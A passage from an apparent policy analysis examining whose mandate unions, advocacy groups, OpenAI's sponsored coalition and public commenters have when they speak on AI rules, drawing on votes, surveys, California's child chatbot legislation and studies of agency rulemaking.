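The first result supports the principle behind the California bill, that a person should make decisions about someone's job. But Pew asked about hiring rather than dismissal, and it did not mention any cost to employers. The nurses' survey fits their union's position, but the union ran it, and nurses who distrusted their hospital had more reason to reply. Distrust of an employer also does not show which tools a nurse would ban, since she could dislike software that sets staffing levels and still welcome a system that warns her about an infection.

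Workers who worry about AI also don't necessarily support any particular rule. A worried accountant may want training, a higher redundancy payment or a ban. None of these four results compares union members with other workers, so they can't show whether unions speak better for their own members than for everyone else. The surveys are also old, since employers now use AI for many tasks it could not do in 2024.

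A better test would be to ask both groups about the same provision and mention its downside. For example, a pollster could ask truck drivers whether they would want a person in every driverless truck if this made it harder for their company to compete. Drivers who belong to the Teamsters might answer differently from drivers who own their trucks.

### The actors' votes

Contract votes avoid some of these problems, because members vote on actual terms that they will have to work under. SAG-AFTRA published the result and turnout of its 2023 vote on a film and television contract, which followed a strike partly over AI. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* gives the result and turnout for the 2026 vote. The last two columns of the table show turnout multiplied by each side's share of the vote.

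| Contract | In favour | Turnout | Yes votes, as a share of all eligible members | No votes, as a share of all eligible members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78.33% | 38.15% | 29.9% | 8.3% |
| 2026 | 91.42% | 19.25% | 17.6% | 1.7% |

The majority grew between the two votes, but the share of all eligible members who voted yes fell by about two-fifths. The share who voted no also fell. Members had three weeks to vote on the 2026 deal, and fewer than one in fifty voted against it. Some opponents may not have voted because they expected to lose. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that approval had been widely expected.

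The published totals also do not show how many voters work in film and television, so turnout among the actors most affected could have been higher or lower than the overall figure. The union's board had approved the deal first, in 2023, with 86% in favour (Fortune, 2023). Support was therefore somewhat higher on the board than among the members who voted.

Members also had to accept or reject each contract as a whole. The 2026 deal raised payments for popular streaming shows and arranged to merge two pension plans. On AI, it covered synthetic performers, which are AI-generated actors that do not copy a particular real person. To use one, a studio must show that the synthetic performer would bring "significant additional value" compared with a human actor or an authorised digital copy of one. If the union and the studio can't agree, the union can ask an arbitrator for damages.

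Critics inside the union found that test too vague and thought a four-year contract was too long when AI was changing so fast. RedShark News reports that the union will not be able to strike over AI until 2030. An actor who shared these concerns might still have voted yes to protect her pension. The 91% is therefore strong evidence that voters preferred this deal to more negotiation or a strike, but weaker evidence that they liked its AI terms. The same applies to the vote on the union's 2025 commercials contracts, which also require consent and payment for uses of AI. SAG-AFTRA reports that 96.90% of voters approved them.

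The union's leaders reply that no contract could give members everything they want. Its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said the 2026 terms would make synthetic performers "the exception in our industry instead of the rule". In the bargaining over streaming payments, for example, the union wanted more shows to qualify, but the studios instead agreed to pay more for those that already did, according to TheWrap's sources. A survey could have found that actors wanted both, but not which one the studios would concede or what the studios would want in return.

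This defence is harder to apply when members don't get a vote. In January 2024 SAG-AFTRA announced an agreement with Replica Studios, a company that makes AI voices, on terms for copying performers' voices for video games. The union said affected members of its voice-acting community had approved the deal. Steve Blum, a well-known game actor, replied publicly that nobody he knew had approved it, and other voice actors also objected. The agreement required performers' consent and let them refuse further use of their voices in new games, so no member had to take part. But actors who refused could still lose work to those who agreed. A vote of the union's game actors would have shown how many accepted that risk.

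### The teachers' union and its AI partners

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced a National Academy for AI Instruction, with $23 million over five years from three AI companies. Microsoft promised $12.5 million, OpenAI $8 million plus $2 million in technical help, and Anthropic $500,000 (Gecker, 2025, *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training*). The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers, or $57.50 per teacher. The National Education Association, the largest American teachers' union, took a $325,000 grant from Microsoft.

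The money could influence the AFT, but the union does not depend on it. It comes to $4.6 million a year, or roughly $2.50 per member, while AFT locals pay the national union about $245 a year per member at the standard rate. The academy is more open to influence, because the companies supplied its entire announced budget.

Weingarten defended the arrangement by saying nobody else had offered to help: "We went to them — they didn't come to us." AFT's *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* (2025) called it a "strategic necessity, not blind trust". Under the arrangement, educators rather than companies design the courses, and the union owns the material. However, a blog compiled for members, *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), complained that the union had not published the contracts or a full account of the money.

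Teachers who attended the training had mixed views. At an early workshop in San Antonio, Gecker met a first-grade teacher who called the tools "amazing" and planned to make bilingual flashcards with them, and an English teacher who asked whether AI would replace all teachers. In May 2026, *Will AI Help or Overwhelm Students?* (Shen, 2026) reported that teachers at another session were keen to use AI for planning lessons but worried that it would weaken students' thinking. Such reports can't show how common each view is, and the teachers who most distrust the academy are unlikely to attend.

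That month the AFT took a harder line. Weingarten called for no AI tools for elementary school pupils, a ban on companion chatbots for students under 16 and a tax on large technology companies, according to Sparks (2026), in *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans*. She said the academy's funders had kept their promise not to influence its courses, but had been slow to accept its safety standards because they would have to change their products. The union is probably not trying mainly to please these funders, since it proposed to tax them. They may still benefit if thousands of teachers get used to their products.

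The July convention tested members' support for this combination of training and limits. The executive council's Resolution 49 contained the new demands and a promise to promote the academy. The Washington Teachers' Union, the AFT's local in the capital, submitted a rival, Resolution 50. In it, the local accused the AFT of "too close relationships" with companies whose "thinly veiled sales pitches" were damaging the AFT's credibility. Resolution 50 would have committed the AFT to press for a block on AI use until strict regulations were in place, and to support members who refused to use AI.

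A convention committee recommended number 49, the leaders' plan, and marked number 50, the local's version, as "precluded", so passing number 49 would rule out number 50. Delegates approved the leaders' plan. Unless the convention amended the text, a delegate who wanted the tax but not the academy had to support both measures or oppose both. The vote gives the AFT a mandate for its plan that few other groups could match, but it does not show how many delegates would have chosen the local's version if they had voted on each resolution separately.

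In September, AFT (2026) announced a "National AI Safety & Privacy Standard" with Microsoft, which it described as legally enforceable. The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) objected that no members had voted on the deal or been consulted. It also reported that the agreement expires after two years, protects only school districts that ask for it, and excludes general products such as Microsoft 365 and Copilot, which many schools use every day.

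The site is generally hostile to union leaders, and its complaint about consent is only partly fair. Two months earlier, delegates had approved a plan that committed the union to develop "gold standards" for AI in schools and to seek a ban on companies that would not meet them. They had therefore approved the aim, but not the exclusions or the two-year limit. The union could reply that it can't reopen a negotiation with Microsoft each time a delegate objects to a clause. It could still publish the full text and ask the next convention to approve or reject any renewal. By November, the union had announced a second binding agreement, with Anthropic (AFT, 2026).

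### Who gains from data centres?

The AFT also wants legal limits on the carbon emissions, water use and energy use of data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Its Washington local wanted to go further and support locals that fight data centres near their schools. Construction unions have more reason to welcome data centres, because electricians, pipefitters and labourers can earn good wages for months or years on a single site. These unions have often supported such projects when the developer agrees to hire union members.

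Each union's position reflects the interests of its dues-paying members. Suppose a data centre needs 1,500 building workers for two years and 100 permanent staff afterwards. The electricians' local would focus on the construction jobs, while a teachers' local in the same town might worry about noise at a nearby school and possibly higher electricity bills for its members. But teachers can also gain from data centres. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of them, taxes on data centres provide a large share of the county's revenue, some of which pays for schools.

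The building trades and the AFT both belong to the AFL-CIO, so an official who asks for "labour's view" of data centres may get an answer that covers only what they agree on, such as decent wages on the site, and leaves out whether to build. The official would learn more by asking the unions separately, and would also need to ask the residents, whom neither union has a mandate to represent.

### Representation for workers without a union

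Several proposals would give other workers a say in how employers use AI. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever* cites AI as one reason for sectoral bargaining. Under this system, unions negotiate with many employers at once, and the agreement applies to a whole industry or region. The Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ* notes that American labour law has not traditionally worked this way. American unions mostly bargain with one employer at a time.

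A more modest version is a standards board, which brings together representatives of workers, employers and usually the government to recommend minimum conditions for an industry. California has had one for large fast-food chains since 2024. Four of its nine seats go to restaurant companies and franchise owners, four to employees and their advocates, and one to a member of the public. A similar board for call centres could, for instance, propose a ban on disciplining workers because of an AI score alone.

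In July 2026 Harvard's Center for Labor and Just Economy published model laws for states that want to create sectoral systems. One of them, *Expansive Board* (2026), would let workers and employers jointly propose minimum standards "under active state supervision". The supervision matters because antitrust law can treat a wage agreement between competing employers as illegal price-fixing, unless a state has chosen to replace competition and oversees the result. The centre's *Model Sectoral Law User Guide FAQ* (2026) presents sectoral systems as an addition to workplace bargaining rather than a replacement for it.

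These boards would cover far more people than unions do, but often with a weaker mandate. The governor and legislative leaders choose the members of California's fast-food council, so cooks cannot vote out their representatives. If unions nominate the workers' representatives, most of the industry's employees may still have no say in the choice. A state could instead let every worker in the industry vote for them, though turnout might be low among people who change jobs often. The representatives would also need staff who understand the software. New America's *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (2026) argues for funding worker and community organisations so that they can take part where key decisions are made.

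In Germany, staff in a company with at least five permanent employees can elect a works council, whether or not they belong to a union. The employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor staff, and since 2021 it has been easier for the council to bring in an AI expert at the employer's expense. American employers could not simply copy this, because federal law forbids them to set up or control bodies that deal with them over working conditions. Congress passed that rule in 1935 to stop companies from creating unions that they controlled.

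## Who speaks for users, children and the general public?

Chatbot users have no equivalent of a works council. They share no employer, do not know one another, and mostly have too little at stake in any single rule to join an organisation over it. Some write to officials themselves, but often about different subjects from those that organisations raise. Groups that speak for users can seldom show that users authorised them to, so they rely on expertise, surveys, or the complaints and lawsuits they have handled for particular people.

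### How five groups raise money and choose positions

Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit, tests products and publishes the results. BEUC, in Brussels, is an umbrella body for more than forty national consumer organisations. EFF and EPIC go to court and write to regulators about free speech and privacy. Common Sense Media reviews films, games and apps for parents and campaigns for laws to protect children.

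| Group | Main sources of money | Who decides its positions | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Reports | Subscriptions and donations, but no advertising | Policy staff, under a board | Product tests and surveys |
| BEUC | Fees from member organisations, and EU grants | Staff and member organisations | Members' research and consumers' complaints |
| EFF | Individual donors, with some foundation and company money | Staff lawyers and technologists, under a board | Lawsuits and technical knowledge |
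| EPIC | Foundations, individual donors and leftover money from class-action settlements | Staff, under a board | Lawsuits, complaints to regulators and public records |
| Common Sense Media | Foundations, donors and companies that license its ratings | Staff, under a board | Reviews and surveys of families |

None of the five groups asks users to vote on its position on an AI bill. That matters less when a group reports facts that officials can check for themselves, whether or not its subscribers approved of the work. In 2025, for example, Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products and found that four had no meaningful safeguard against copying someone's voice without permission.

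Other positions depend on principle. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. EFF urged it to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the government may not make itself the judge of truth (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*). Some users would probably like the government to police chatbots' accuracy, but EFF is acting as their trustee, based on its own view of what free speech requires.

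Fundraising appeals can make these groups' support look broader or simpler than it is. EFF's website says, "If you use technology, this fight is yours", which covers almost everyone. EPIC (2026) says its work "is funded by the support of individuals like you", but foundations also pay for much of it. Common Sense Media (2026) says its ratings and research reach more than 150 million users, but a parent who looks up a film's age rating has not taken a position on chatbots.

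### Two ballot measures become one

In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed AB 1064, a bill sponsored by Common Sense Media. It would have stopped companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations with them. Newsom feared the bill might unintentionally ban children from using chatbots at all. He signed a narrower law, SB 243, which requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal users and to remind known minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine.

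Californians can also pass laws by popular vote. Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure that went further than the vetoed bill and would have let harmed children sue, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. In December OpenAI proposed a rival measure that largely reflected existing law. CalMatters (2026) reports that under each proposal, the measure with more "yes" votes would win.

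On 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It left out Common Sense Media's original bans on smartphones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of erotic talk, according to Redwood City Pulse's *OpenAI, children's advocates join forces on initiative to protect kids from chatbots* (2026). OpenAI accepted duties that SB 243 does not contain, including independent audits, parental controls and a ban on advertising aimed at children.

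James Steyer, founder and head of Common Sense Media, said the organisation had written the measure and that competing ones would have confused voters. He was willing to use either the ballot or the legislature. A joint measure was arguably sensible, because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064 and the company could afford a large campaign against a measure it disliked. If, for example, Steyer thought his own measure had a 40% chance of passing and a joint one had 80%, the joint one would be better for children as long as it offered more than half as much protection.

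In KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, explained the company's cooperation by saying that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust was important for the "societal license to be able to operate". Amba Kak, a co-director of the AI Now Institute, which favours regulation, is more critical of AI companies' motives. She says in the institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash* that public fear of AI has made it untenable for companies to oppose every rule, so they put themselves "in the driver's seat" instead.

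### Did the measure protect children or OpenAI?

Other child-safety groups had lobbied alongside Common Sense Media for years but were not part of the negotiations. John Bennett, director of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, objected to this in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. He also found the tactics puzzling, because campaigners usually start with a very strong proposal and bargain down.

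In February, Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) sent legislators a letter with eight objections. The signatories included leaders of Children Now and Mothers Against Media Addiction. In March, EPIC and other signatories wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the measure, which they described as "designed to protect OpenAI, not children".

The filed text of the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk, 2026) supports the critics' main objections. Its definition of "severe harm" covered only serious physical injuries linked to suicide, self-harm or violent threats. A company could therefore have left depression out of its yearly risk assessment unless it expected physical injury to follow. Only the attorney general could have enforced the new duties. Families could still have sued under SB 243, but not for a breach of the new duties.

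Relying on the attorney general also meant depending on state funding. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's legislature, estimated that regulation and enforcement would cost the state millions to tens of millions of dollars a year.

Some of the criticism went further than the text:

- **Class actions.** The letter warned that the measure appeared to prevent them under any law. The clause it cited preserved claims by individual children and parents but did not expressly ban class actions, although a company could have argued that it implied a ban.
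- **Warnings to parents.** The critics wrote that a company had to be certain that a child "will" suffer severe harm before it told a parent. The text required only a "material risk" of such harm.
- **OpenAI's status.** They thought OpenAI was probably exempt from the limits on selling children's data because it was a nonprofit. But OpenAI runs ChatGPT through for-profit companies, which a nonprofit foundation controls.

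Common Sense Media also overstated what the measure would do. It announced that the measure would stop chatbots from manipulating children by "simulating romantic relationships". The text covered romantic role-play only if it was sexually explicit, told the child to engage in sexual conduct, or materially interfered with real relationships. A chatbot that played a 14-year-old's affectionate boyfriend might still have been allowed.

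Bennett's strongest argument was that the measure would be hard to amend later. Legislators would have needed a two-thirds vote to change it, and any change would have had to further its purposes. This was more flexible than California's default, under which legislators cannot amend a voter-approved law without another public vote. But the law would still have been much harder to strengthen than an ordinary statute, in a field where products change every few months.

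### A coalition and its sponsor

Common Sense Media met the opposing groups in February, and the measure's backers put it on hold to negotiate with the legislature, according to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, which supported the effort, asked child-safety groups in March to endorse a list of policy priorities.

Several of the coalition's supporters did not know that OpenAI was behind it, the San Francisco Standard reported. *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*, Gizmodo's summary of the Standard's findings, says the coalition did not mention OpenAI in its outreach messages or on its website, though the company was its only funder. An unnamed nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling" on learning this. At least two groups withdrew. OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo before publication.

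OpenAI's role was on the public record. The company's own filing with the state, *Statement of Members* (2026), includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI" in the name of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. The form is dated 8 January, and Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI executive, signed it on 22 January. NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces with a group called the Parents and Kids Safe AI coalition", according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*. That wording suggests that OpenAI had joined an existing group, not that it was paying for one.

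Mysterium VPN, a software company whose blog also summarised the Standard's report, writes that emails in February described the ballot measure as "sponsored by Common Sense", and that OpenAI's name appeared only in small print on a flyer. Futurism called the coalition a front group. If the reports are right, it acted like one towards the charities it recruited. It did not hide its sponsor from the state, which had the name on file, but few charities search campaign-finance records before they answer an email.

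The groups that withdrew did not necessarily disagree with the coalition's priorities, which the Standard called "vague but fairly uncontroversial", and OpenAI could argue that the priorities were the same whoever paid for the campaign. But a coalition also uses its members' reputations. A legislator who saw a dozen children's charities on a list would have taken them for independent supporters, and a charity might reasonably refuse to create that impression for a company that families were suing over their children's deaths.

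### What the legislature passed instead

Legislators took up the subject in SB 1119. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a 1 July hearing, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), describes the bill and a parallel one as building on "the framework proposed in the initiative". The table compares the joint measure with the bill as it stood at that hearing.

| Subject | Joint ballot measure, January | SB 1119, July |
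|---|---|---|
| Harm that companies must assess | Serious physical injury linked to suicide, self-harm or violent threats | Foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination |
| Lawsuits by families | No claim for a breach of the new duties | A child who suffers actual harm can sue, or a parent can on the child's behalf |
| Public enforcement | Attorney general only: up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct or false information | Public prosecutors: up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation, or $15,000 for an intentional one |
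| Age checks | The company's own estimate, or a signal from the device or app store | The age signal that a 2025 state law requires from devices |
| Warning parents of a risk | In a "timely manner", unless a warning is not in the child's best interest | Within 12 hours |
| Independent audits | Every year, with full reports confidential | Every year, with full reports confidential |

The penalties could differ greatly. If a company negligently left a required safeguard off 1,000 children's accounts, the July bill would have allowed a penalty of up to $5 million. Under the joint measure, the maximum would have been $1 million if a court counted each account as a violation, but $1,000 if it counted the whole failure as one.

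Gizmodo noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also heads a company that sells age verification. This is weak evidence of a motive, because the joint measure let each AI company use its own technology to check ages. The critics instead complained that companies could substitute their own estimates for the state's system, which makes it harder to establish what a company knew about a child's age.

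Common Sense Media and several of its critics, including Children Now, supported SB 1119 at the July hearing. Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, also supported it but wanted a stronger bill. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. They complained about the cost of audits, the number of ways to sue and the difficulty of defining psychological harm to a "reasonable child".

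OpenAI was not on the July register. On 28 August OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom that it "strongly supports" the bill and listed seven provisions it favoured, including age checks, audits and parental controls. The list did not include the families' right to sue. OpenAI also called the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations "integral" to a safe service for teenagers, whereas the bill limited that memory by default. The letter is therefore not evidence that OpenAI wanted every provision.

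The bill passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4. Newsom signed it on 10 September (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, who are suing OpenAI, called the law "a serious and much needed step forward".

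Legislators had narrowed some provisions since July. In the final version, families can sue if a company fails to make crisis referrals, warn parents, provide default protections or prevent harmful output, according to *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Companies must warn a parent only if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm or they know the child has already self-harmed.

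The critics have the better case on content, because the law gives families a right to sue that the joint measure withheld. Common Sense Media can reply that its measure supplied the framework, and that a company whose lobbyists had fought the previous year's bill supported this one. Nobody can say whether the legislature would have acted as quickly without the ballot measure. Newsom had already promised to work on a new bill when he vetoed AB 1064.

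### Users whom the coalition left out

Adam's Law also affects adults. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Adults mistaken for teenagers could lose features they pay for, and some adults may not want a company to infer their age at all. EFF has long opposed mandatory age verification for such reasons.

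Most Americans seem to disagree with EFF on this. A 2023 Pew Research Center survey found that 71% of US adults favoured requiring people to verify their age before using social media. The question was not about chatbots, and it did not mention what people would have to hand over. If opinion on chatbots is similar, EFF is defending users' privacy against what most users say they want. That is legitimate as long as it does not present its view as the majority's.

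Teenagers had even less of a formal voice. About half of American teenagers use companion chatbots, according to a Minnesota report that the committee's staff cited. That suggests many would object to losing the chatbots, though it does not show that they are safe, and Common Sense Media considers them unsafe for anyone under 18. The bill's register lists no organisation that teenagers elect. Encode has the closest link to teenagers, since Sneha Revanur founded it when she was 15.

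### OpenAI's questions about its critics

In 2025, a year before the dispute over the coalition, OpenAI accused its critics of hiding their own backers. Elon Musk was suing the company over its plan to become a more conventional business. OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to several small nonprofits that had criticised the plan, including Encode and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI).

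O'Leary, the executive who later signed the coalition's state filing, was then a lawyer speaking for OpenAI. In The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, she says the aim was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations". She wanted to know whether the groups' backers held shares in OpenAI's competitors, and accused the groups of dodging the question.

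OpenAI had some reason to ask Encode about Musk. Encode had filed a court brief supporting his attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring, and a company is entitled to investigate whether its opponent in a lawsuit is paying for apparently independent support. But according to Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, the subpoena also covered Encode's communications about SB 53, California's law on the largest AI developers. Those communications had little obvious connection with a dispute over OpenAI's corporate structure. Calvin said Encode objected and handed over no documents.

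The public evidence of a link to Musk was thin. CANI's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, and OpenAI suspected a connection to Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla. The owners, an elderly couple, said they had named the company after the street, which used to be Tesla Street. The groups deny any ties to Musk or to Meta, another OpenAI competitor. Revanur said that Encode respected OpenAI and wanted its mission to succeed.

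On O'Leary's broader question, there is better evidence that some of the people who pay for AI safety advocacy own, or have owned, part of a competitor. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main donors to Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds many AI safety groups, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

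Donors who invested in Anthropic may have reasons to fund advocacy other than helping the company. Open Philanthropy began making grants on AI risk in 2015, six years before Anthropic was founded, and gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Rules such as SB 53 also apply to Anthropic. A donor who believes that advanced AI is dangerous might well fund campaigners and also invest in a company that promises to be careful. But that investment may bias the donor towards the company when judging which rules are reasonable, so a group with such donors ought to name them when it comments on AI developers.

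The same standard applies to OpenAI and the child-safety coalition, but the two cases differ in the power each side had. Charities that felt misled could withdraw their names and talk to reporters. A small nonprofit that receives a subpoena must pay a lawyer to answer it, even if it has nothing to hide, and other groups that see this may hesitate to criticise the company.

### What polls can and cannot settle

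Polls can be used to check claims about the public without relying on any group's membership. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% said AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) found that pattern in all five surveys it compared. In one of them, a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

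Groups that want stricter rules can fairly say that the public shares their general concern, and a trade association would be wrong to describe the public as eager for faster AI development. But the polls do not help an official choose between EPIC, Common Sense Media and OpenAI, because all three said they wanted stronger protections for children.

Steyer defended the joint measure by citing Common Sense Media's own polling, which he said found overwhelming support among California voters for stronger AI protections for children. People who preferred the vetoed bill, the joint measure or Adam's Law could all have answered yes, as could a parent who wanted only better parental controls. The polling therefore supported his claim that voters wanted the state to act, but not his decision to give up families' right to sue under the measure.

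The public's worry about AI, like workers' fears, does not point to one policy. Someone who fears for human survival may want a treaty between governments and have no opinion on how long a teenager should talk to a chatbot. Many parents would probably approve of a two-hour daily limit, but fewer might if a pollster told them that the company would have to estimate the age of everyone in the household.

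A more useful poll would ask about the actual dispute. For example, it could ask whether families should be able to sue an AI company that breaks a child-safety rule, or only the attorney general, and mention that lawsuits might lead some companies to stop serving children. It would also survey teenagers, with their parents' permission, because AP-NORC surveyed adults and nobody under 18 could have voted on the ballot measure.

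## Do officials check whom a group represents?

A poll can test a group's claims about the public, but officials seldom have a poll on the exact question the group raises. They usually have only the group's letter, and in most consultations on AI nobody has to check the group's claims about its members, mandate or funding. Public bodies do check such claims in some other settings, such as when a group sues or bargains on other people's behalf.

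### What the law requires

The legal scholar Ronald Levin notes that courts and agencies in the United States have added much to the short text of the Administrative Procedure Act over eight decades. But the duty to answer significant comments depends on a comment's content, not on whom its author represents.

*Federal Rulemaking* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require commenters to disclose their identities or agencies to verify them. An association therefore does not have to prove its identity or provide a membership list when it comments on a proposed rule.

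US lobbying law does not fill this gap. The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires organisations that lobby to register, and sometimes to name other organisations that fund and help direct the lobbying. But a written comment in a public proceeding does not count as a lobbying contact. Inventing members is still risky, because knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency can be a crime. Vaguely claiming to represent "the interests of" three million businesses is much less risky.

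An organisation that wants to meet a European commissioner must first join the EU's Transparency Register, where it lists its goals, its affiliations and its spending on lobbying. A group that does not represent commercial interests must also name any contributor that supplied more than €10,000 and more than 10% of its budget. However, the EU's auditors found in 2024 that a group could avoid disclosing its funding by registering as a representative of its own members' interests. Organisations can also answer a European Commission consultation without registering, because the online form has a space for the register number but accepts replies without one.

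British departments come closest to asking groups about their mandate. Many of their consultation papers ask representative groups to summarise whom they represent and, where relevant, whom they consulted in reaching their conclusions. A group that ignores this request faces no penalty. The statutory lobbying register covers consultants who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants for paying clients, so it normally excludes a trade association's own staff.

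Some public bodies are much stricter. A US association that challenges a rule in court on its members' behalf must usually identify at least one member whom the rule would harm. Federal officials normally hold a secret ballot of the workers before an American employer has to bargain with a new union. In the EU, federations of employers and unions can negotiate agreements that become law, and the Commission must check that the signatories are representative enough. An EU court confirmed this duty in 1998, after an association of small firms challenged an agreement on parental leave that larger federations had negotiated without it.

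In these cases, the group's action can bind people who took no part in it or give them legal rights. A comment binds nobody, which is a fair reason to require less proof of whom the commenter represents. That reason is weaker when an official relies on the comment as evidence of what small businesses or parents want.

### How much officials care who is writing

In 2018 GAO surveyed 52 offices in ten US agencies that receive many comments. None rated an individual commenter's identity as extremely important to its analysis, and only one rated a commenter's organisation that highly. Officials from eight of the agencies said they considered the substance of a comment rather than its author.

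This is a sensible way to treat arguments, but it does not help an official judge a claim about what an association's members want or can manage.

Officials give some commenters extra attention. Lawyers at the Interior Department told GAO that they may take particular note of comments from law firms, because these help them prepare for possible lawsuits. Staff at the Food and Drug Administration reread comments from a sample of important groups, including trade associations and patient groups, to make sure they have not missed an issue. A familiar organisation's comments may therefore get a second reading that others do not, although nobody has confirmed whom that organisation represents.

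The public record can make outside checks difficult too. On one docket, GAO found more than 37,000 duplicate comments posted under separate names, each with a copy of the same person's letter attached, so any changes the other signers had made were lost. In bulk downloads from regulations.gov, the field for a commenter's organisation is blank, so Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, had to infer from the comments' titles which comments to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) came from organisations. They estimated the share at 28.6% with one method and 14.4% with a stricter one.

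### Do comments change the rules?

Checking whom a group represents would matter little if comments had no effect. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to a summary by Tran and colleagues, about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy.

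An agency that cites a comment without changing the rule has not necessarily ignored the commenter, since some commenters ask it to keep a provision as it is. But the finding shows that a group can't prove its influence by counting how often an agency mentions it.

*DOCKET* reports that agencies took wording directly from 11% of the comments on provisions they modified and 26% of the comments on provisions they added. These percentages leave out comments on provisions that stayed the same, so they offer less support for a more hopeful view than they first seem to. When agencies answered comments, they agreed with 25%, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. The 36% with which they agreed at least partly is close to the one-third of citations that came with a change in Love's study, although the two measures differ.

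Fan and Yao looked at individual obligations in EPA rules, such as a single deadline or reporting duty. The agency revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. Among obligations in the same rulemaking, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter in their sample had mentioned. The agency revised 62.3% of obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter, so opposition was no more effective than support.

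Agencies may also have settled much of a rule before they invite comments. Holm and Goodwin (2025) point to organised groups' influence before and during the formal comment period. Better disclosure in comments would not reveal what a group said at an earlier private meeting.

Mass campaigns seem to have the least direct effect. *Lost in the Flood*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, covers 1,049 campaigns in which organisations gave supporters a letter to send to the EPA, during 22 rulemakings between 2012 and 2017. The agency responded to most campaigns, but what they asked for had little consistent relationship to what the final rules contained.

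Both industry and advocacy groups run mass comment campaigns. Prasad's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?* lists 691 campaigns by sponsor, in a table drawn from an earlier paper by Balla's team. Environmental groups ran 411 of them, and agriculture, energy and other industries ran 198. The letters averaged 223 words, which leaves little room for the technical evidence that agencies must answer.

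A campaign can still work indirectly. *Chapter 5 Conclusion*, part of a study of public pressure on agencies by the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord, suggests that campaigns attract the attention of members of Congress. Coalitions with more members of Congress on their side were more likely to win. But the same news coverage may have prompted both the campaign and the politicians, so this pattern does not prove that the letters led the politicians to get involved.

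### How three governments used comments on AI

*Lost in Translation*, by Susan Aaronson and Michael Moreno, compares an American consultation on AI models whose weights anyone can download, an Australian one on safe and responsible AI, and a Colombian one on a national plan for adopting AI.

| | United States, 2024 | Australia, 2023 | Colombia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reply | Five weeks | Nine weeks | Nine days |
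| Responses | 326 | 510, of which the government published 447 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Individuals (36% of published responses) | Academics (58%) |
| Trade associations | 9 | 30 | Not counted separately |
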